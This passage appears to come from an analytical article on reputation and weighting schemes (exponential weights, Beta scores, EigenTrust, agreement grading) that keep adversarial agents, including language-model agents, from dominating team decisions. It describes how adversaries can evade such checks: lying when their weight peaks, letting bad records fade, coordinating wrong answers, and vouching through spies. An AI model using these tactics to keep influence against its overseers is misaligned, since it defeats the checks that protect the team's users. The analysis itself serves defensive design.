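Exponential weights use the same records, but the gap of 0.15 accumulates in the exponent each round, so at η = 0.1 the honest agents reach half of the weight after about 27 rounds. The table compares the two methods, with times calculated from the formulas using average losses. The Beta scores start at 0.5, and honest agents are right 75% of the time throughout.

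| Adversaries against honest agents | Accuracy of each adversary | Crossover with exponential weights, η = 0.1 | Crossover with Beta scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 0% | 5.4 rounds | 0.7 rounds |
| 4 against 1 | 0% | 18.5 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 99 against 1 | 0% | 61.3 rounds | 131 rounds |
| 3 against 2 | 60% | 27.0 rounds | never |
| 4 against 1 | 60% | 92.4 rounds | never |
| 99 against 1 | 60% | 306.3 rounds | never |

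Averaging is faster than exponential weights against a few constant liars at this learning rate, because an agent's first wrong answer alone lowers its score from one half to one third. Averaging fails when the adversaries are numerous or often right. An adversary can therefore keep its influence under averaging by giving enough correct answers, while under exponential weights it has to match the honest agents' accuracy.

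The 27 rounds are only a typical time, and a small gap takes much longer to show reliably. If the three adversaries all give the same answer in each round and the honest agents err independently, the honest pair is ahead after 27 rounds in only a little over half of teams. That share reaches 98% after about 110 rounds.

### Weights below zero

Exponential weights can reduce an adversary's influence almost to zero, but a vote can also make use of agents that are reliably wrong. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a vote between two options. If the options are equally likely to be right beforehand, the voters err independently, and each voter is right with a known probability *p* whichever option is correct, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds:

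weight = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

An agent that is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. At 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, the weight is zero. Below that it is negative, so a vote for one option counts as evidence for the other. An agent that is right 5% of the time gets −2.94, which makes it more informative than the honest agents.

The Beta score estimates *p*, and putting it into the formula gives a weight of ln((*r* + 1)/(*s* + 1)). After 20 rounds, an honest agent with 15 right answers has a weight of 0.98, while an agent that has always been wrong has a weight of −3.04. With these weights, a team with the three constant liars would be right every time on questions with two options, even when both honest agents are wrong, which no weighting with positive scores could achieve. With four options the gain is smaller, because a constant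 liar's vote rules out only one option and leaves three.

The log-odds formula depends heavily on the assumption that agents err independently. If 99 agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right in about 98% of rounds and should outvote one honest agent that is right 75% of the time. If the 99 always give the same answer, their majority is right only 60% of the time. Their log-odds weights add up to about 40 in either case, against 1.10 for the honest agent, so the honest agent never catches up. With exponential weights, it overtakes the group after about 307 rounds. Exponential weights may waste useful information from weaker agents, but adversaries can't delay the honest agent much by adding more agents that repeat the same answer.

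Negative weights also let a liar do harm simply by starting to tell the truth once the system has learned to invert the liar's reports.

### Trust signals in robot networks

Research on robot networks has produced a similar result without grading answers. Each robot starts with a number, such as a sensor reading, and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its own value and its neighbors' values. The goal is consensus, meaning that all the robots settle on a common value. According to a classical result, well-behaved agents can always agree only if there are fewer malicious agents than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths that link its members.

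Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, overcome this limit by using information from outside the messages. For example, a robot can measure the directions from which a radio signal arrives. If the signals from several supposed robots arrive in almost the same pattern, one device may be pretending to be all of them. Measurements like this give each message a trust observation between 0 and 1, and a value above one half suggests a legitimate sender.

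A single observation may be misleading. Yemini and colleagues require only that the observations be independent and average above one half for legitimate senders and below one half for malicious ones. They also require the legitimate robots to form a connected network among themselves, so that no group of them depends on malicious robots to pass on its values.

Each legitimate robot subtracts one half from each of its observations of a neighbor and adds up the results. It gives the neighbor a positive weight in its average if the sum is zero or more, and no weight otherwise. If the mean observation differs from one half by *d*, the chance of misjudging that neighbor after *n* observations is at most exp(−2*nd*²).

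Under these conditions, Yemini and colleagues prove that the legitimate robots agree on a common value with probability 1, whatever the number of malicious robots. After some finite time, every legitimate robot also classifies all its neighbors correctly and keeps doing so. The proof gives a weaker guarantee about how good the common value is, because malicious values that enter the average early can shift the final result permanently, even though their senders later lose all influence.

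The robots can limit this shift by collecting trust observations for a while before they start averaging. Yemini and colleagues show that, with any chosen probability below 1, the shift stays under a bound that falls exponentially with the length of the wait. Part of this bound is proportional to the number of malicious robots, so the wait needed to offset more of them grows only with the logarithm of their number, as the crossover time does.

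Simulations of the method used 15 legitimate robots and up to 30 malicious ones, each connected to every legitimate robot. In this network, the classical result allows at most two malicious robots. The trust observations were weak, averaging 0.55 for legitimate senders and 0.45 for malicious ones. The malicious robots either reported the most extreme value allowed or stayed close to the legitimate values and gradually pulled them away. With 30 malicious robots, the average shift over 500 runs was small after a waiting period of 100 observations and negligible after 150.

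The formula greatly overstates the risk in this case. With *d* = 0.05 and 150 observations, it gives an upper limit of 47% on the chance of misjudging a given neighbor. For the noisiest observations in the simulations, a normal approximation puts the actual chance at about 1 in 5,000. Yemini and colleagues derive tighter limits for observations whose variance is known.

Yemini and colleagues' rule uses an absolute threshold, unlike exponential weights. It can exclude every neighbor if all of them look malicious, but it fails if malicious senders average 0.6 and legitimate ones 0.7, a difference that exponential weights would pick up. The assumption that errors are independent is also easier to defend for radio noise than for repeated judgments by one language model, whose mistakes may recur from task to task. Even for radio, Yemini and colleagues note that the assumption might fail if the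 robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still.

The waiting period may be unnecessary. In *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, Ballotta and Yemini (2024) let the robots begin averaging at once and use a parameter for how confident each robot is in its judgment of the others. They report that the parameter value that minimizes the final shift depends on the statistics of the trust observations.

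## What does the learning rate change?

Under exponential weights with a constant learning rate, if all agents start with equal scores, the one with the smallest total loss has the highest score whatever the rate. The rate only determines how much extra weight an agent gets for a better record.

Suppose that after 20 rounds, each of two honest agents has made 5 errors and each of three adversaries has made 8. The honest agents rank above the adversaries whether the learning rate η is 0.01 or 1, but their combined share of the weight is 41% at η = 0.01, 47% at 0.1, 62% at 0.3 and 93% at 1. At a rate of zero, all agents' votes count equally in every round. As the rate grows without limit, the rule approaches "follow the leader", which puts all the weight on the agent with the smallest total loss.

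### How long a reliable ranking takes

If luck puts an adversary ahead of an honest agent, no constant rate can reverse the order. Only more rounds can. In each round, the adversary's loss minus the honest agent's loss lies between −1 and 1 and averages γ, the loss gap. If the rounds are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that these differences sum to zero or less after *T* rounds:

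chance of misranking ≤ exp(−*T*γ²/2)

The limit is 0.4% after 20 rounds with a gap of 0.75. A gap of 0.15 is one fifth as large, so it needs 25 times as many rounds, or 500, to reach the same limit, but the crossover time grows only fivefold.

The formula covers one honest agent and one adversary. A team of two honest agents and three adversaries has six such pairs, so the chance that at least one pair is in the wrong order is at most six times the chance for one pair, or about 2%. The actual chances are usually far lower. For example, an honest agent that is right 75% of the time ties with a constant liar only if it is wrong in all 20 rounds, and the probability of that is about one in a trillion.

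Dependence between rounds is a bigger concern. If similar tasks arrive in batches of ten, and each agent gets a whole batch right or wrong, 500 rounds provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones. For a gap of 0.15, this raises the limit from 0.4% to 57%.

### Rates that are too low or too high

The crossover time is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lets three constant liars control a team with two honest agents for 54 rounds instead of 5.

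A high learning rate does no harm against constant liars, because an honest agent can't fall behind them. It is dangerous when adversaries are often right. If an honest agent has made three more errors than an adversary, its score is 74% of the adversary's at η = 0.1, but only 5% at η = 1. The honest agent will catch up in the same round at either rate, because the ranking depends on total losses, but until then it has almost no influence at the higher rate.

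*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) includes a simulation of an extreme case in which the two leading agents err in alternate rounds, and the one with the smaller total loss always errs next. Following the leader is therefore wrong in every round from the second to the 80th, although each of the two agents errs in only about half of those rounds.

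A fixed learning rate also gives a clever adversary a small permanent advantage, as Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) show in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*. In their model, the team has one honest agent, which is right with probability μ, and one malicious agent, which knows every answer and can see the weights. The team's loss in a round is the share of weight on wrong answers.

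Suppose both agents start with half of the weight. The malicious agent lies whenever it holds half. If the honest agent is right in that round, the malicious agent's weight drops by one step, and it then tells the truth until the honest agent makes an error, which brings the malicious agent back to half. In the long run it lies in a fraction 1 − μ of rounds, so its average loss equals the honest agent's and their records never diverge, but its weight is higher when it lies than when it tells the truth.

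This raises the team's average loss above 1 − μ by μ(1 − μ) times the size of the step. For μ = 0.75, the average rises from 25% to 25.5% at η = 0.1 and to 29.3% at η = 1. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run average above 1 − μ², or about 44% in this example, at any fixed learning rate.

### Tuned, decreasing and adaptive rates

The regret bound for exponential weights suggests one way to choose η. If nobody knows how many agents are good, the bound on the team's extra loss is ln(*N*)/η + η*T*/8. The first term falls as η rises and the second grows, and their sum is smallest at

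η = √(8 ln(*N*) / *T*)

For 5 agents and 100 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.36, which gives a bound of 9.0 errors, compared with 17.3 at η = 0.1. If the designer knew that two of the five agents were tied for best, the best rate would be 0.27 and the bound 6.8.

This tuning guards against the worst possible sequence of losses, which makes it slow in easy cases. The formula gives a rate of 0.036 for 10,000 rounds. With one perfect agent and four constant liars, the extra loss is about 5 at the rate tuned for 100 rounds and about 45 at the rate tuned for 10,000, although the liars are just as easy to spot. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the extra loss in this situation grows in proportion to √*T*. They prove the same for the "doubling trick", which is used when the number of rounds is unknown. It restarts the algorithm in blocks of doubling length and discards its records each time.

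A decreasing rate avoids this problem. Mourtada and Gaïffas study the rate 2√(ln(*N*)/*t*) in round *t*, which for five agents is 2.5 in the first round, 0.25 in the 100th and 0.025 in the 10,000th. They recompute every score in each round as exp(−current rate × total loss so far). The gap in total loss between good agents and the others grows in proportion to *t*, while the rate shrinks only as 1/√*t*, so good agents keep gaining weight.

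In the worst case, the extra loss over *T* rounds with *N* agents is at most √(*T* ln *N*), and this limit doesn't require knowing *T* in advance. If the rounds are independent and one agent's expected loss is lower than every other agent's by at least γ, the extra loss is also at most (4 ln *N* + 25)/γ for any number of rounds. For five agents and a gap of 0.75, this second limit is 42 errors, which is lower than the first limit only after about 1,100 rounds.

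The second guarantee doesn't apply to a team with two equally good honest agents, because neither leads the other. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated a similar case, with two leaders that erred half the time and eight agents that erred 70% of the time. The decreasing rate still did better than the constant rate or the doubling trick, because the eight weaker agents lost their weight quickly.

Bayraktar and colleagues also propose a decreasing rate, √(8 ln(2)/*t*) for two agents, and say that it brings the team's long-run average loss back to 1 − μ. Their proof uses a textbook bound for scores recomputed from total losses. But their printed update multiplies the existing score by a new factor each round, so an error in round 1 counts ten times as much as one in round 100.

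The difference matters if the malicious agent tells the truth for 1,000 rounds and then always lies. With recomputed scores, an honest agent that is right 75% of the time catches up around round 1,333, and by then the team has been wrong in about 25% of rounds. The printed update gives the early rounds so much weight that the honest agent doesn't catch up until about round 1,760, and by then the team has been wrong in about 43% of rounds. A longer truthful period at the start doesn't lower this figure, so the claimed guarantee holds for recomputed scores but not for the printed update.

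Adaptive algorithms set the rate from the losses they observe. One of them, AdaHedge, keeps the rate high while the evidence is clear and lowers it when the leading agent keeps changing. This helps most when a good agent and a slightly worse one make nearly all the same errors. Suppose an adversary copies an honest agent's answers but adds an error in one round out of 100. It never does better than the honest agent, so even a high rate is safe. At a constant rate of 1, the honest agent's score is *e* (about 2.7) times the adversary's after about 100 rounds. With the decreasing rate in a team of five, reaching that ratio takes about 1,550 rounds.

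### Larger teams learn more slowly when they share one reward

The same learning rate η can change scores at very different speeds under different rules. Because the contributions in Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule sum to 1, a typical score moves by η/*N* per round. At η = 0.1, that is 2% in a team of five and 0.2% in a team of fifty.

Suppose the team keeps failing and a perfect judge divides all the blame equally among the adversaries. Two honest agents facing three adversaries take 12 rounds to gain most of the weight, while 20 honest agents facing 30 adversaries take 122. With exponential weights, both teams take the same number of rounds.

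Raising η in proportion to team size restores the speed at which scores change, but it also lets a single bad judgment do more damage. A team of fifty would need η = 1 to match a team of five at η = 0.1. At that rate, an agent assigned all the blame for one complete failure drops to a score of zero, and no later multiplication can raise it. An even higher rate could make the score negative. Multiplying by exp(η × contribution × reward) keeps every score positive, though one bad judgment can still remove most of an agent's influence.

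### Letting an agent recover

Exponential weights count old errors as much as recent ones. Suppose a team consists of one honest agent and one adversary that errs 40% of the time. A faulty tool makes the honest agent wrong for 100 rounds, and after a repair it errs only 25% of the time. By the time of the repair, the honest agent has made, on average, 60 more errors than the adversary. It then closes the gap by 0.15 errors per round, so it needs about 400 rounds to catch up, whatever the learning rate.

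Exponential averaging shortens the memory. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, use it in networks where agents decide whether to pay the cost of sharing estimates with their neighbors. Each agent keeps a score for each neighbor:

new score = *r* × old score + (1 − *r*) × latest action

The action is 1 if the neighbor shared and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues argue that running totals, like eBay's, and plain averages, like Amazon's, allow cheating because they give old results so much weight.

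When such a score tracks right answers with *r* = 0.9, an agent can go from 0 to above one half with seven right answers in a row. But the score stays noisy no matter how long the team runs. If an honest agent is right 75% of the time and an adversary 60%, the adversary has the higher score in about 16% of rounds. At *r* = 0.99 this falls to less than 0.1%, but going from 0 to above one half takes 69 right answers in a row.

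Exponential weights can also apply a forgetting factor λ (lambda), like the one in the Beta reputation system, to each agent's total loss. The difference between two agents' totals then levels off at γ/(1 − λ), so the ratio of their scores also stops growing.

A minimum weight limits how far an agent's score can fall. Yu and colleagues set a small positive minimum. In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) use a more general form of this, moving the weights back into a chosen region after each round. This lets them extend guarantees about a single best predictor to cases where the best predictor changes.

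*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced the fixed-share rule. In its simplest form, the rule takes a small fraction α of every agent's weight after each update and divides the total equally among the whole team. Herbster and Warmuth compare their algorithms with the best sequence of experts that switches *k* times. For losses of at most 1 per round, one of their algorithms has an extra loss of order *k* ln *N* + *k* ln(*L*/*k*), where *L* is that sequence's loss, and the number of rounds doesn't appear in this expression. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune α automatically, using memory that grows with the number of agents times the number of rounds.

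The table applies these changes to the team with the faulty tool. The figures come from average losses at η = 0.1.

| Rule | Rounds for the repaired agent to draw level | Adversary's weight share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 400 | 0% |
| With forgetting factor 0.99 | 126 | 18% |
| With a minimum of one tenth of the highest score | 154 | 9% |
| With fixed share, α = 0.01 | about 85 | 23% |

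Faster recovery also helps adversaries, because each rule returns influence to any agent with a bad record. An adversary that knows the rule can wait for its record to fade.

These rules also make the number of adversaries matter again. With one honest agent against 99 adversaries that are right 60% of the time, plain exponential weights eventually give the honest agent nearly all the weight. Its long-run share is only about 4% with the forgetting factor, 9% with the minimum and 35% with fixed share. A designer who expects a large hostile majority can therefore tolerate much less forgetting than one who mainly expects honest agents to break down and recover.

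### Limiting what one round can do

When losses lie between 0 and 1, exponential weights limit how much a score can fall in one round. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the limit is 9.5%. Ghasemi and Crowley's grid experiment allowed much larger losses, so a single faulty check could have reduced a truthful evaluator's score to almost zero.

*Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) adds an explicit limit on how fast weights can change. Experts vote on software updates for a blockchain, and each expert's weight follows their share of correct predictions. That share varies a lot in early rounds, so the weight moves towards it by at most a fixed percentage per round. The weights still settle at each expert's long-run accuracy.

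The limit protects honest agents from early bad luck, but it also protects liars. With a limit of 2% and equal starting weights, two honest agents need at least 11 rounds to outweigh three constant liars, even if the honest agents are always right. Without the limit, one round would be enough.

Another approach is to make scores fall quickly and rise slowly, so an agent can't easily repair its reputation between attacks. In 2005, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu proposed *TrustGuard*, a framework for peer-to-peer networks. Its trust model targets malicious members that keep changing their behavior to gain an advantage.

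With multiplicative scores, the asymmetry between rewards and penalties has less effect than it seems to. Suppose a right answer raises a score by 2% and a wrong one lowers it by 10%. The logarithm of an agent's score is then 0.02 × rounds − 0.125 × errors. The first term is the same for every agent, so each agent's share of the total weight is the same as under ordinary exponential weights with η = 0.125.

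Asymmetry matters if scores have a ceiling or if the system excludes agents below some threshold. With a ceiling, an agent can't use a long run of good answers to build up a reserve of reputation for later attacks. A threshold can exclude honest agents, because with these percentages an agent needs to be right about 84% of the time to keep its score from falling. An honest agent that is right 75% of the time would eventually drop below any threshold, even though it might be the best agent on the team.

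### Agents that nobody asks

All these recovery rules assume that the system keeps grading every agent. To save money, it might stop giving tasks to agents with low scores. An honest agent with an unlucky start could then no longer produce the evidence needed to restore its score.

Suppose a system keeps Beta scores for an honest agent that is right 75% of the time and an adversary that is right 60% of the time. It asks each agent once, and from then on asks only the one with the higher score. In 15% of cases, the honest agent answers its first question incorrectly and the adversary answers correctly, which leaves the honest agent's score at one third and the adversary's at two thirds. The adversary's score then has only about a 4% chance of ever falling below one third. So in about 14% of cases, the system never asks the better agent a second question.

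Exponential weights are less prone to this lock-in because their scores never rise. If agents that nobody asks receive no loss, the active agents' scores fall with each error until an idle agent has the highest score again. Rules that reward success can keep the active agents ahead indefinitely. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, an agent can get stuck even while still answering. If the coordinator ignores its answers and its teammates ignore its messages, its contribution is close to zero, so its score hardly changes even when it is right.

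Yu and colleagues describe a mutual version. If a neighbor refuses to share for long enough, its score decays towards zero, which keeps the other agent from sharing with it. This can make the whole network permanently uncooperative, and they introduced their minimum score to prevent it.

A minimum score helps only if the system keeps collecting evidence about the agents at that minimum. A system that always picks the two highest-scoring agents will ignore an agent at the minimum just as it would one at zero. It could instead ask every agent but give the low-scored ones little weight, or ask each low-scored agent in a random 5% of rounds. The second option requires fewer queries but is slow, since collecting 20 graded answers from one agent takes about 400 rounds.

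Sometimes evidence is missing about answers rather than agents. In the blockchain setting of Amanatidis and colleagues, only the update that wins the vote is used, and nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have worked. An expert that supported a better but rejected update therefore gets no credit for it.

Learning only from the chosen option is called the bandit problem, and it weakens the main advantage of exponential weights in large teams. Mourtada and Gaïffas note that the best worst-case guarantees for bandits grow as √(*NT*), compared with √(*T* ln *N*) when every agent's loss is visible. Ignoring constants, the bandit guarantee is nearly five times worse for 100 agents, and it doubles when the number of agents quadruples.

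## What happens when agreement stands in for the truth?

The scoring rules described so far require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many tasks have no reference answer or test, so systems grade agents by how well they agree with each other, or let them rate one another. MiniRep, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, grades each answer partly by its support among the other agents and partly by a small language model's judgment of it.

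Agreement is cheap to measure, but it favors whichever side already holds most of the weight.

### Two camps

A simplified team shows how the scores move. The results here are derived from the update rule and are not published findings. Suppose that in every round the honest agents all give one answer and the adversaries all give another. The system adopts the answer with more weight behind it. It then applies exponential weights, with a loss of 0 for agents that gave the adopted answer and 1 for the rest. The weaker camp's scores shrink by a factor of exp(−η) per round while the stronger camp's stay the same, so after *t* rounds

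ln(stronger camp's weight ÷ weaker camp's weight) = ln(starting ratio) + η*t*

The camp that starts with more than half of the weight ends up with practically all of it. An even split is unstable, because one round decided by a tie-break is enough to start shifting the weight toward one camp.

If all scores start out equal, the larger camp wins. The honest pair in the team of five begins with 40% of the weight and falls below 1% after 42 rounds at η = 0.1, or after 5 rounds at η = 1. A higher learning rate makes constant liars win sooner here, whereas with correct grades it shortened the time they stayed in control. The honest agents' accuracy does not appear in the formula, so they would lose influence just as fast if they were never wrong.

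With softer grading, the balance point is still one half. Suppose each agent's loss is the share of weight behind answers other than its own. If the honest share is *w*, the logarithm of the honest-to-adversarial weight ratio changes by η(2*w* − 1) per round, which is zero when *w* is one half and negative when it is lower. At η = 0.1, the honest pair's share falls slowly at first, from 40% to 39.5% in the first round, and drops below 1% after about 65 rounds.

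On yes/no questions, an honest agent that makes a mistake agrees with the liars and gets a good grade for it. When liars hold most of the weight, an honest agent that is right 60% of the time loses less of its score than one that is right 90% of the time. After 50 rounds at η = 0.1, the weaker agent's score would be about 4.5 times the better agent's.

The tipping point is exactly half of the weight only if each camp always answers as a block. Suppose the two honest agents hold just over half of the weight, but they err independently and their wrong answers match nobody else's. They outvote the three adversaries only when both are right. If each is right 75% of the time, this happens in 56% of rounds, so they still gain weight on average, but only one eighth as fast as if they always answered as a block. At 70% accuracy, they win only 49% of rounds and tend to fall back below half.

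### Why agreement cannot identify the honest camp

A better formula for measuring agreement would not solve the problem. Suppose A and B answer yes, no, no to three questions, and C, D and E answer no, yes, yes. If the right answers are yes, no, no, then A and B are honest and the other three are lying. If the right answers are no, yes, yes, the reverse is true. The pattern of agreement is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only this pattern must assign the same weights in both, and will favor the liars in one of them.

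The symmetry remains even when agents make random errors. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability *a*, and each adversary works out an answer in the same way but reports the opposite, so it is right with probability 1 − *a*. If we swap the two groups' roles and reverse the correct answer in every round, each possible table of reported answers is exactly as likely as before. Collecting more rounds therefore doesn't help us tell which group is honest.

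The argument assumes that yes and no are equally likely to be right beforehand. If the designer knows that the right answer is usually no, they can identify a camp that usually says yes as the adversarial one. But that knowledge is a kind of outside check.

With more than two options, the adversaries have to coordinate to preserve the symmetry. If each of the three adversaries gave a different wrong answer, they would rarely agree with anyone, while the honest pair would stand out by agreeing whenever both were right. The adversaries can remove this clue by all giving the same plausible wrong answer.

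A system can also use evidence other than agreement. The language model in MiniRep reads the content of each answer, so the symmetry argument does not apply to its judgments, though it can still make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also group agents that run on the same underlying model and don't count their answers as independent support. If the three adversaries in the example shared a model and the honest agents ran on two others, two of the three groups would be honest. An attacker could regain the majority by running the adversaries on more models.

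Statisticians call this difficulty label swapping. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model of observers who classify the same cases with unknown error rates. Each case has a hidden true class, and each observer has a probability of reporting each class given the true one. The usual fitting method starts from a guess at the true classes, estimates every observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

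With two classes, we can swap the class names and change every observer's table to match. An observer who was right 75% of the time is then right 25% of the time, but the data are exactly as probable as before. The model therefore has two equally good solutions. Fitting usually starts from a majority vote, which leads to the solution in which most observers are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method was the one that failed in Ghasemi and Crowley's ten-option experiment, doing no better than a plain average when 80% of the evaluators were biased. Its losses were already rising at 40%, when most evaluators were still truthful. Ghasemi and Crowley blame the method's assumption that the majority opinion correlates with the truth. In the original model, that assumption comes from the starting guess, so a few cases with known answers could replace it.

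### How many rounds need an outside check?

Suppose the system checks a random fraction *p* of rounds against a reference answer and grades the rest by agreement. The threshold below is again a derivation. It assumes that the adversaries hold most of the weight, always give the same wrong answer, and can't tell which rounds the system will check. Honest agents are right with probability *a*, and their mistakes never match the adversaries' answer.

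In a checked round, an adversary has a loss of 1 and an honest agent has an average loss of 1 − *a*, so the honest agent gains *a* on the adversary. In an unchecked round, the adversary has a loss of 0 and the honest agent a loss of 1, whatever it answered. The average change in the logarithm of the honest-to-adversarial ratio is therefore

η × [ *pa* − (1 − *p*) ]

This is positive only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *a*)

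At 75% accuracy, the system has to check more than 57% of rounds. Even if honest agents are always right, it has to check more than half. On yes/no questions, the honest agents' mistakes match the liars' answer, so they lose only *a* per unchecked round on average, and the system has to check more than half of rounds at any accuracy above zero.

If the system instead leaves scores unchanged in unchecked rounds, the negative term disappears. The crossover then happens for any *p* above zero, but takes 1/*p* times as many rounds. Ghasemi and Crowley's system works this way. The table gives average crossover times for the example team at η = 0.1.

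| Rounds checked | Other rounds graded by agreement | Other rounds ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.4 rounds | 5.4 rounds |
| 80% | 10 rounds | 6.8 rounds |
| 60% | 81 rounds | 9 rounds |
| 50% | honest agents lose ground | 11 rounds |
| 10% | honest agents lose ground | 54 rounds |
| 1% | honest agents lose ground | 541 rounds |

In the rows where the honest pair loses ground on average, a lucky run of checks can still lift it above half, and from then on agreement works in its favor. If the two honest agents are always right or wrong together, the chance that this ever happens is about 24% when half of the rounds are checked, and about four in a million when a tenth are checked.

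A designer could also keep the agreement grades but use a smaller learning rate for them. With checks in 10% of rounds and 75% accuracy, an agreement grade would have to count less than one twelfth as much as a checked one. Until the honest agents cross half, those grades only slow them down, so ignoring agreement is safer until the checks have shown which agents are reliable.

### A short list and a few trusted data points

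Agreement can still narrow the possible answers, even when it can't settle which is true. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a fraction α of the points come from the source of interest. The rest are arbitrary, and an adversary may have chosen them after seeing the good points. When α is one half, the bad points can be an exact copy of the good ones, shifted by a large amount. No method can then identify the real half, but a method can report both possibilities.

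An algorithm for list-decodable learning outputs a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Balcan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008. It works because bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the result only a little, while bad points that differ a lot form their own clusters, which the algorithm can treat as separate candidates. The list stays short because, if a fraction α of the data is good, only about 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the good one.

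For estimating an average in many dimensions, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of order 1/α is enough. If σ (sigma) limits how widely the good data spread in any direction, the best candidate's error is at most of order

σ × √( log(2/α) / α )

When α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

In the "semi-verified" setting, somebody has carefully checked a small sample of the data. About log(*m*) verified points should be enough to choose among *m* candidate answers. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives crowdsourcing with a mostly unreliable or malicious crowd as one application.

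In a team of agents, the candidates would be groups of agents that keep agreeing with one another. If a tenth of the agents are honest and vote as a block, there can be at most ten blocks of that size, however the adversaries split up. The system can then grade each block on a few checked tasks and follow the one with the fewest errors. Using the Hoeffding limit from before, the number of checks that keeps the chance of picking a wrong block below δ (delta) is

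2 × ln( (*m* − 1) / δ ) / γ²

With a loss gap of 0.75 and δ = 1%, this gives 25 checks for ten blocks and 33 for a hundred. Charikar and colleagues do not prove this result, which adapts the idea to teams and requires at least one good block. Their theorems cover good data drawn independently from one source. If honest language models share a mistaken belief, the right answer may not be on the list.

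### Trusted peers in EigenTrust

A system can also start from a few trusted raters instead of checked answers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents such a method for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answered requests with fake files.

Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative totals with zero, then divides by the sum so that its ratings add up to 1. This stops malicious peers from inflating each other's ratings without limit. The algorithm then gives more weight to the ratings of trusted peers, which changes everyone's trust values, and repeats until the values settle:

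new trust in *j* = (1 − *b*) × [ sum over *i* of (trust in *i*) × (*i*'s rating of *j*) ] + *b* × *p*(*j*)

Here *p*(*j*) divides one unit of trust among a few peers that the designers trust from the start, and is zero for all other peers. The constant *b* sets how much of the total trust returns to these few peers in each step.

Kamvar and colleagues explain the formula with a random walker who moves from peer to peer, using the current peer's ratings to choose the next one. A peer's trust value is the share of time the walker spends at that peer. Malicious peers that rate only each other form a trap, because a walker who enters the group never leaves. The *b* term gives the walker a regular chance to jump back to a trusted peer.

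A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose honest peers, including the trusted ones, mistakenly give a fraction ε of their trust to malicious peers, which give none back. The malicious peers' long-run share of the trust is then

(1 − *b*)ε / ( *b* + (1 − *b*)ε )

With ε = 5%, they end up with all the trust if *b* is zero but only about 17% if *b* is 0.2. The number of malicious peers doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger number matters only if it leads honest peers to make more mistakes.

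The simulations had 60 ordinary honest peers and 3 trusted ones. Malicious peers made up as much as 70% of the network, which left the trusted peers at about 1.4%. When 40% of the network was malicious and the malicious peers all vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Some of the fakes were mistakes by honest peers, which sent a bad file 5% of the time. Kamvar and colleagues call the trusted peers essential and warn against including any member of a malicious group among them. Without trusted peers, malicious peers greatly raised their trust values by vouching for each other.

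Besides the three trusted peers, the figures depend on honest ratings that rest on an outside check. A peer that downloads a song can play it to find out whether it is real, but an agent that reads another agent's mathematical proof may not be able to tell whether it is correct. The simulations with large shares of malicious peers also assume that the network computes the trust values correctly. In the distributed version, several peers compute each value and settle disagreements by majority vote, which a coordinated group of more than 40% of the network could influence.

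EigenTrust also assumes that peers that provide good files give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues tested "spies" that provided real files to earn trust and then vouched for peers that sent fakes. With spies, the malicious group had to supply about 400 real files to get 5,000 fake ones downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when malicious peers mixed real and fake files themselves. This is a reason to track an agent's reputation for good answers separately from its reputation for good ratings.

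Like exponential weights, the trust values are only relative. Awasthi and Singh (2016) point out in *Absolute Trust* that this matters most when every peer that responds to a request is malicious.

### Feedback in agent registries

The ERC-8004 standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 with two registries, one for agents' identities and one for feedback. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operators can rate the agent by paying a transaction fee. The standard also describes a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the task.

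In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for a declared proof of payment or a link to a specific task or tool, either of which would suggest that the reviewer had used the agent.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
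| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A review without a proof isn't necessarily fake, because the standard makes the proof optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked at payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind that agents commonly accept there, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Even these figures are generous, since they include reviewers who never paid the agent they reviewed.

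Many of the reviewing accounts also appear to share an owner. When Xiong and colleagues removed feedback from accounts with a shared source of funds, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no feedback left. Shared funding suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it.

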